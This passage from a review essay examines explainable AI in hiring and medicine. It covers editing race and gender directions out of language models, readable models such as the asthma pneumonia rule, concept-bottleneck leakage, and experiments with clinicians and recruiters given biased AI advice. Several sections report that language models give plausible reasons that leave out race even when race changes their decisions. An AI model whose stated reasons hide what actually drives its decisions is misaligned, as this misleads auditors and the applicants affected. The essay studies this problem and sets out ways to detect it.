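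This is compatible with what Karvonen and Marks found. Suppose a model decides mostly on experience and skills, and race changes one decision in ten. An explanation that mentions only experience and skills will score well because it helps an observer predict most decisions, but it omits the one criterion that a rejected applicant could challenge in court. Mayne and colleagues found no sign that models were especially misleading about race or sex on the income data, where education and occupation were bigger problems. But explanations score well on their measure by covering the criteria that matter most often, which are rarely the ones an auditor is worried about.

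Models can sometimes report quite precisely how heavily they weigh each criterion. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained language models to make decisions using random weights for the properties of each option, then asked them how heavily they weighed each property. The answers were fairly accurate, and the models could not have guessed them from common sense because the weights were random. Further training on such reports made them more accurate, including for weights that had not been deliberately trained into the models. To check a model's stated weights, an employer would still need to compare them with weights measured in an experiment like the one at Malt.

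Roy and colleagues found that the reasons a system gives can also fail to match its decision when someone makes an improper request, so a record of those reasons does not by itself reliably show how the system reached its decisions.

### Editing a criterion out of the model

If warnings in the instructions don't prevent bias and the written reasons don't reveal it, another option is to change the model itself. Karvonen and Marks did this while the model was running, without retraining it. As a language model reads a résumé, each layer turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers called an activation. Information about race and gender tends to lie along particular directions in these lists, much as the aneurysm concept did in the TCAV method.

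To find the direction for race, the researchers ran the model on short made-up scenarios about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group. If r₁ and r₂ are the two averages in one layer, and σ is the usual spread of each number in the list, then

u = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ σ, rescaled to length 1

b = ½ (r₁ · u + r₂ · u)

The vector u is the direction that separates the groups, and b is the midpoint between them along that direction. For each activation v from a real résumé, the program then computes

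v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

This moves the activation to the midpoint along the race direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. For example, let u be (0.6, 0.8) and let the two groups lie at 3 and 1 along it, so that b is 2. An activation of (4, 2) lies at 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4, which is 2 past the midpoint. The program subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (2.8, 0.4), which lies at 2. Every résumé ends up at the same point along the race direction, whatever the applicant's name. The program repeats this in every layer and does the same for gender.

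The method requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks tested it only on four models with public weights: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Gemma 3. Before editing, Mistral accepted Black candidates about 11 percentage points more often than white ones when given Meta's company description. Editing reduced this gap to nearly zero. Across all models and settings, the remaining gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

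Editing had modest side effects for most of the models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral lost 0.1 points, Gemma 2 lost 0.5, the larger Gemma 3 model lost 1.1, and the smaller one lost 3.7. In settings where a model had shown no bias, editing changed the share of candidates it accepted by at most 1.8 points. A cruder version that set the race and gender components to zero, instead of moving them to the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

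The edit also worked on less obvious cues. The researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit largely removed this preference, even though the researchers had derived the direction from scenarios unrelated to colleges. This suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to the college's reputation. Because changing the internal representation changed the decisions, this result is stronger evidence about the criterion than anything the models wrote.

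Someone still has to name the unwanted criterion first. The experiment covered only Black and white candidates and men and women, used only information technology résumés, and left detailed job descriptions out of the instructions. The gaps are also averages, so a name could still help one résumé and hurt another in an edited model, much as the model in the first table gave 10 points for a man's certificate and 6 for a woman's.

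## Comparative evidence: readable models, and outcome testing without explanations

Karvonen and Marks's editing method works only on criteria that someone already suspects, but a readable model can also reveal unsuspected ones. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when the stakes are high, courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones, whose rules are secret or too complicated to follow.

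Her main argument is that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because otherwise it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and readers can't tell which cases those are. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica approximated the courts' COMPAS risk scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal record, so the approximation could use race even if COMPAS doesn't. Her objection is strongest against methods that imitate a model, such as LIME, and weaker against tests that change one input and rerun the model itself.

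### Short rules and points tables

Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Typing errors are also more likely on long forms. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%.

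The program that wrote these rules searched for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. A similar program produces points tables. One table, which predicts arrest within three years of release, has five lines. They include one point for two or more prior arrests, one point for being 18 to 24, and minus one for being 40 or older. The points convert to a risk:

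risk = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(1 − points))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points therefore has a risk of 73%.

A readable rule can still be a bad reason for a decision. The three-rule list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no criminal record will be arrested, only because he is young and male. A judge can easily see this and object to it, which is an advantage over COMPAS. But the list's accuracy, which matches that of COMPAS, doesn't justify keeping the man in jail.

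Rudin suggests a law against using opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which anyone who wants to use an opaque model has to prove that no readable one is about as accurate. Few opaque models would pass, since it is very hard to prove that no such readable model exists. Rudin also makes a weaker proposal, which seems more practical. It would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are.

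### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models comes from a medical research project in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes how researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 86% on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

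Another program, less accurate but readable, learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team showed this rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that treated them as outpatients because of their low predicted risk would have removed the care that kept the risk low.

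A test on held-back records would not have revealed the danger. The patients in those records had received the same intensive care, so using the asthma rule would have improved a model's score.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the rule too. They could have corrected this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they had no way to find out what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, for instance, the networks might have learned that they were safe to send home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma rule, but the researchers could correct that by changing one weight.

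Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets with a generalised additive model. Instead of fixed points, such a model gives each property a curve, so that risk can stay flat until the age of 50 and then climb. Their version also allows some pairs of properties to interact:

risk score = base + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A doctor can view each f as a curve, or as a coloured grid if it covers a pair of variables. The probability of death is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−risk score)). A base score of −2.2 gives a probability of 10%. A very high fever adds about one point to the score, which raises the probability to 23%.

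The model had 56 such terms and was trained on part of a dataset of 14,199 patients. It reproduced the asthma rule and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, probably for the same reason. The earlier project had missed these last two patterns. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape, which led the researchers to discover that nobody in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently treated such rates as normal and entered zero.

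The asthma prediction was correct, since these patients did die less often under normal care, but the hospital needed to know who would die without being admitted. This mismatch resembles the confusion of cost with need in the model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Health systems were already using that model when the researchers exposed its fault, whereas the asthma rule came to light before any hospital had acted on it, because someone could read it.

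### What readability costs in accuracy

Readable models have done about as well as opaque ones on tables of patient data. For images, the nearest equivalent is a partly readable network called a concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe its two stages:

concepts = g(image)

prediction = f(concepts)

For a knee X-ray, g is a neural network that estimates ten features radiologists use, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. From these ten numbers alone, f predicts how severe the arthritis is. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that number and get a new prediction.

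| Task | More readable model | Opaque model | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | Additive model: 85.76% | Boosted trees: 84.93% | AUC, higher is better |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | Additive model: 78.33% | Boosted trees: 78.35% | AUC, higher is better |
| Severity of knee arthritis | Concept model: 0.418 | Ordinary network: 0.441 | Typical error in grades, lower is better |
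| Species of bird in a photograph | Concept model: 19.9% | Ordinary network: 17.5% | Share wrong, lower is better |

The first two rows don't include a neural network. Caruana and colleagues report that the networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about two percentage points on this pneumonia dataset, so they were roughly level with the additive model. The paper gives no additive result for the other dataset, where the networks beat logistic regression by nine points. The model for hospital returns is only loosely "readable", because it has more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can look at the handful that matter most for one patient but is unlikely to study the rest.

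Rudin also reports that in 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it. An additive model did as well as the opaque ones and won a prize, although the organisers hadn't asked for a readable model. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of the methods differed by at most 1%. The team gained more from reading the models and correcting the data errors this exposed, a benefit that a comparison on a fixed dataset doesn't measure.

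Image models can be made only partly readable, and doing so takes more work. Someone has to label the concepts in the training images, and g is still an opaque network. Rudin describes another design, in which the network compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from. But the viewer can't see why the network rates two heads as similar.

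For vibration records, the closest comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, whose network identifies the fault and estimates how many knocks occur per second. It also marks when it detects knocks, so an engineer can look for them in the raw recording. In tests with four network designs and three public datasets, these extra outputs caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that a network can give engineers something to check while staying about as accurate. It doesn't show that a readable model could match the network, because the network is as opaque as before.

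### Information hidden in the concepts

A concept model can pass its second stage information that has nothing to do with the concepts. Suppose g gives "bone spur" a value of 0.90 on X-rays from one hospital and 0.95 on X-rays from another. Both values mean there is a spur, so the concept is accurate. But f can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart, just as the pneumonia networks did. Researchers call this leakage, which is different from data leakage between training and test sets.

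*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a way to detect it. The researcher trains one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the values from g, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. If the second classifier does better, the values from g contain extra information.

The way a concept model is trained affects how easily leakage can happen. Training both stages together can adjust the concept values to suit the final prediction. In the bird experiment, Koh and colleagues got an error of 19.9% with joint training and 24.0% when they trained the stages separately. Some of this difference may come from leakage, although the error rates alone can't prove it.

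One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before it reaches f. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that rounding reduced accuracy from 39.3% to 38.0% on a 100-class image set and made almost no difference on birds. Park's own model also uses yes-or-no concepts but accounts for which ones usually occur together. It reached 72.4% on birds, compared with 67.5% for the ordinary concept model without rounding. If a user specifies that a bird has a black crown, the model also raises its estimated probability that the throat is black.

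*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales needs another way to pass on that information. The paper shows that a model can use leaked information and still respond correctly when a user corrects its concepts.

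This is a reasonable defence of accuracy, but the leaked information makes the model less readable, because a doctor who sees ten sensible concepts can't tell whether that information describes the knee or the hospital. Yes-or-no concepts greatly reduce this risk, but g may still detect a concept from the wrong part of the image. Espinosa Zarlenga cites earlier work with heatmaps which found that accurate concept predictions can rely on unrelated features.

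### Scoring first and explaining afterwards

A language model that both judges an applicant and gives the reasons can leave out the real criterion. Vyas, Chakraborty and Gupta (2026), in *JobMatchAI*, separate the two tasks. Their system ranks jobs for a person who uploads a résumé. A fixed formula computes the score, and a language model then puts it into words:

score = 0.35 × skills + 0.25 × experience + 0.15 × location + 0.10 × salary + 0.10 × similarity of the texts + 0.05 × company

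Each factor lies between 0 and 1. A job with factors of 0.9, 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, in that order, scores 0.82. The language model is given the six factors and the evidence behind them but not the original documents, and it can't change the score.

Vyas and colleagues checked 95 of the resulting explanations and found no unsupported claims. When a factor was below 0.5, the explanation nearly always mentioned the weakness. But only 67 of the 95 mentioned the factor that contributed most to the score, and for weaker matches the share was below 60%. Users can see the six numbers, so these omissions do less harm than they would in a system that shows only text.

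However, the formula's scores depend on the accuracy of the factors. In its default setting, the program that reads résumés finds only 12% of the skills in them, although 94% of those it finds are correct. A user could understand the whole calculation and still get a poor score because the program missed a skill. The system orders its results somewhat better than a keyword search does, but its first 100 results include only 35% of the relevant jobs, compared with 57% for the keyword search. Users can change the weights with sliders, which suits job seekers, but an employer who used the same formula to reject people would have to justify giving skills a weight of 0.35.

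Chen and colleagues use a similar design for maintenance reports, in which the diagnosis is final before the language model starts to write. Even with detailed instructions not to add anything, the language model included unsupported claims in 10% to 12% of the reports. Training it further reduced this to 2%.

### Testing outcomes instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also distrust explanations but draw a different conclusion. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, they argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and that medicine should rely on rigorous validation instead. Medicine already works this way to some extent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long removed as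 much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back, until clinical trials proved the theory false.

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, defends the preference for interpretable models but reports that several authors consider it a possible "lethal prejudice". On that view, patients are worse off if a readable model diagnoses them less accurately.

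The best evidence for outcome testing is a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

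The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. This is a demanding test because it counts cancers that neither the software nor the radiologists noticed. The researchers wanted to rule out that AI increased interval cancers by more than 20%.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
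| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI. The true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met its goal but did not prove a reduction. The gain in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* adds that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

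These rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply that screening with AI caught about 340 cancers and missed 82, while screening without it caught about 260 and missed 93. So AI helped find roughly 80 more cancers but prevented only about 11 interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have stayed unnoticed for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and these figures don't show how many.

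The trial still directly compares what happened to women screened with and without the software, which no heatmap can do. It tested the software together with radiologists, so it doesn't show that the software would be safe on its own. It also doesn't reveal the software's criteria. A woman whose cancer the screening missed can't learn from the trial why the software rated her mammogram low-risk, or whether it would make the same mistake again.

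Trials are also slow. Almost five years passed between the first assignment and the published result. A company may have retrained its network several times by then, so the evidence for the old version may not fully apply to the new one. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* warns of a similar problem when a model moves to a new setting, where it could stay accurate while relying on different features. In reply to the critics, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of control over these tools.

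The asthma case is the strongest objection to relying on outcomes alone. A trial would probably have exposed the rule eventually, but only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care. Reading the model revealed the rule without harming anyone. But the doctors noticed it because it contradicted what they knew, and they might have missed a less surprising one. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* treats accuracy, faithfulness and benefit to patients as separate properties that each need their own evidence, which seems right.

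### The applicants nobody hired

Outcome testing is much harder in hiring, because rejected applicants go to work elsewhere and the employer never sees how they would have performed. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, a missed cancer was usually diagnosed later, and a factory can take apart some of the machines that its monitor passed as healthy.

Suppose a firm uses a model to hire 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 80 of them do well. The firm knows that 80% of its hires were good, but the equivalent of the trial's sensitivity is the share of good applicants that the model found:

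sensitivity = 80 ÷ (80 + good applicants rejected)

The sensitivity is 80% if 20 of the 900 rejected applicants would have done well, and 17% if 400 would have. The firm's records are the same in both cases. The firm also can't use them to tell whether the model rejects good applicants from one group more often than from another.

The firm could find out by hiring some rejected applicants at random. If it hired 50 and ten did well, it could estimate that about 180 of the 900 would have done well, which gives a sensitivity of 31%. But with a sample of 50, the true number could easily be anywhere from 100 to 300, and comparing two ethnic groups would take many more hires. Giving extra credit to uncertain cases, as the second model of Li and colleagues did, provides some of this information and costs less because it doesn't choose people at random. The firm also has to decide what counts as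 doing well. If it uses managers' ratings, a manager who knows that someone got the job by lottery may rate that person differently.

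## Experiments and surveys with people who receive explanations

Scoring models often only give advice, and a doctor, recruiter or factory worker makes the final decision. If the explanation for the advice looks wrong, that person might reject the advice and avoid a mistake. To test this, researchers show some people a model's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation.

An experiment on whether explanations improve people's decisions has to include wrong advice, because when the advice is always right, any explanation that makes people follow it more often will also make them more accurate. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice.

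### Doctors with biased advice

In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave clinicians deliberately biased advice. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. Each read nine short descriptions of patients' cases, with test results and a chest X-ray. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it.

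According to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, the first two vignettes came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of those predictions came from a fairly accurate model and three from a biased one. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, gives the example of a biased model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw a heatmap with each prediction. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

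Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each kind of advice.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps made up for only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models. The true effect could plausibly be from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat. But even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have done better without AI. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

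Jabbour told MDedge that the researchers had designed the heatmaps to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model wasn't working properly. The heatmaps did point to the shortcut, so a faithful explanation can fail because the person who sees it doesn't act on it. Heatmaps of real networks are often less faithful.

The heatmaps could still be worth having. If we take the figures at face value, advice with heatmaps does more good than harm if fewer than about a third of the predictions are biased, compared with about a fifth for predictions alone. But part of that advantage comes from the larger gain with accurate advice, and the study was too small to show that this difference is real.

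### Biased recommendations for job applicants

Human review is the main safeguard in hiring too. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. They tested how well this review works by giving people biased recommendations without reasons.

The 528 participants, whom the researchers recruited online, each had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who chose him. Other volunteers had rated the work histories of the four qualified candidates as about equally good, and names and club memberships signalled race. Since participants had to choose three people, they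 had to favour one group. These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner:

| AI recommendations | Share that favoured white candidates | Chance that a participant favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
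| Only non-white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

The researchers took the moderate level of bias from tests of three real language models. Participants reproduced this moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the extreme recommendations only slightly. Even participants who considered the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for these jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones.

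Explanations might not have helped much here. The four candidates were equally good, so no single choice was a mistake, and a recommendation could have truthfully praised the chosen candidate's experience. Karvonen and Marks found that language models gave such neutral reasons even when race changed the decision. An employer would have to compare many decisions to see the bias.

Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect a racial group with an idea such as high status. They chose about 13% more candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025), co-author Aylin Caliskan supports educating users but doesn't want to make them solely responsible, because the scientists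 who build these systems know the risks.

### Reasons written by language models

A written explanation can include much more than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and a short description. A control group worked without AI. The others got a diagnosis from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats:

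| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the advice when diagnosis and reasons were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning is statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the model's errors, but the last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. Those who saw the reasoning accepted correct advice a little more often, and GPT-4 also gave them more correct diagnoses.

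The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. When they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, they found no significant effect of format, though this left out cases in which the AI's help mattered more. Errors in the reasoning seemed to make little difference. When the diagnosis was correct, radiologists accepted it 91% of the time with correct reasoning and 94% of the time with faulty reasoning.

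*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared 153 primary care doctors with 623 members of the public. Participants diagnosed skin diseases with help from an AI system that gave either a prediction alone or a prediction with similar images, a heatmap or a written explanation. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, written explanations gave the public the largest improvement when the AI was right, about 13%. But MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the public trusted written explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing.

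The doctors were harder to mislead, but they didn't clearly benefit from the explanations either. Digital Health Insights reports that their accuracy improved by 17.7% with a written explanation and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but this difference could be due to chance.

Better explanations can make even people who read scans more likely to accept wrong advice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment in which Jiyoung Song and colleagues had ten readers interpret 100 chest images with advice from OpenAI models. Higher-quality reasoning from the models made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but it also multiplied their odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71, which would raise a 40% chance to 53%. In one case, the model mistook a benign-looking tumour of the chest lining for a different cancer and gave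 a persuasive account of the scan, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Researchers often blame over-reliance, or automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

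An explanation can increase this tendency by making the advice look better supported. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) discusses an experiment in which 220 physicians received advice on chest X-rays. Some saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical X-rays. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, which are too close to show a difference. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether or not it was correct. Three radiologists had produced all the explanations to imitate an AI system, so the explanations influenced physicians by being plausible, without revealing what any network had used.

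Another proposed cause is anchoring, or holding on to the first answer one sees. Xu and colleagues found that both doctors and the public did worse when they saw a wrong AI answer before making their own judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared people's judgments of tissue images before and after they saw AI advice, and reports a 7% rate of automation bias, defined as giving up a correct answer for a wrong one. That is far below the losses in the mammogram study, perhaps partly because these participants had already committed to an answer.

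One drawback of asking people to decide first is that they may then use the AI only to confirm their first impression. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them early but made little difference once doctors had formed a theory. These findings are compatible because early advice has more influence, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues also think a list of five diagnoses can discourage doctors from considering any others.

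People may also lack the time or knowledge to check an explanation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors worse. The people who screened résumés had less than a minute for each one. The clinicians in Jabbour's study presumably knew that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, but they also had to realise that a coloured patch over the bones meant the model had relied on that area. Most were not specialists in reading such images. These causes overlap, and most of the experiments were not designed to separate them.

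### Heatmaps that helped factory workers

The best evidence that explanations can help people catch errors comes from a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had workers inspect 200 pictures of products each, making 9,600 decisions in total. Every worker saw a quality score from a neural network, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of possible defects. The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays.

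| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faulty and faultless products, or on X-rays with and without lesions. The heatmaps raised it in both experiments. With heatmaps, factory workers followed correct predictions and overruled wrong ones more often. Radiologists also followed correct predictions more often, but if anything they overruled wrong ones less often.

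The most likely reason is that factory workers could check what the heatmap highlighted. They could compare each product with a picture of a faultless one, so if the heatmap marked a component that was present and intact, they could see within seconds that the network was wrong. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient without the disease, and a pale patch in the lung can be hard to interpret even when the heatmap marks it. The workers were inspecting products rather than maintaining machines, but an engineer who can compare a highlighted vibration with a known fault frequency is in a similar position.

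By the same reasoning, an explanation should help a recruiter catch some errors but not others. If a model rejects an applicant for lacking database experience, the recruiter can check the résumé for that experience. But the recruiter can't tell from the résumé whether the model would have counted the missing experience against the applicant under a different name.

A few results look even better than the one at Siemens. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that heatmaps raised radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9%. However, only three radiologists took part, and they read the same scans first without heatmaps and then with them, so some of the gain may have come from reading the scans a second time.

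The benefit of explanations also depends on the recipient's experience. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study in which 106 radiologists and 117 other physicians received advice on chest X-rays with or without visual annotations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* reports that the less experienced physicians gained the most from explanations, while the experts did not benefit significantly. But inexperienced people are also the easiest to mislead when the advice is wrong.

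### What people want and what helps them

Doctors often want explanations that experiments don't clearly support. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists told interviewers that the most important features were a heatmap and the model's confidence in each finding. One said they felt more confident with a heatmap "because I can see what it saw". Some also wanted to know why the AI had reached its conclusion.

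*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heatmaps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts had better results in several studies. The reviewers called the evidence methodologically fragile and rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

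Surveys can make explanations look more useful than they are when they measure the wrong benefit. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* showed doctors an example of heatmaps for brain tumours, then asked whether explainability would build their confidence and make them more comfortable with AI. Even if doctors sincerely answer yes, their added confidence helps patients only when the model is right.

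People are also poor judges of which explanations help them. The radiologists who worked with GPT-4 found the three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy was almost ten points higher with the best format than with the worst. The physicians in the experiment with boxes and typical X-rays did not rate the two kinds of advice significantly differently either. Doctors may also say they are sceptical of AI advice and then follow it, as the people who screened résumés did.

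The confidence levels that radiologists ask for also have drawbacks. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* tested pharmacists who checked whether bottles contained the right medicine. Pharmacists relied too heavily on an AI that gave only its verdict. When the AI also showed its uncertainty, they more often rejected correctly filled bottles that it had suggested they accept.

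Applicants need explanations to decide whether to challenge a rejection or what to change before applying again. Counterfactual explanations seem well suited to this, but they may also persuade people to accept a bad decision. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested explanations of an AI's predictions about business processes. Among participants who believed the AI had low accuracy, counterfactual explanations raised the average agreement score from 3.16 to 3.48. Explanations that showed the importance of each property lowered agreement.

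### How far the experiments resemble real work

Most of these experiments were short online tasks with no real patients or applicants. Doctors may check the advice less carefully than usual when they can't harm anyone, or more carefully because they know researchers are watching. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, radiographers and students read X-rays on their own devices, which probably lowered their accuracy. The clinicians in Jabbour's study were younger than average, with a median age of 34.

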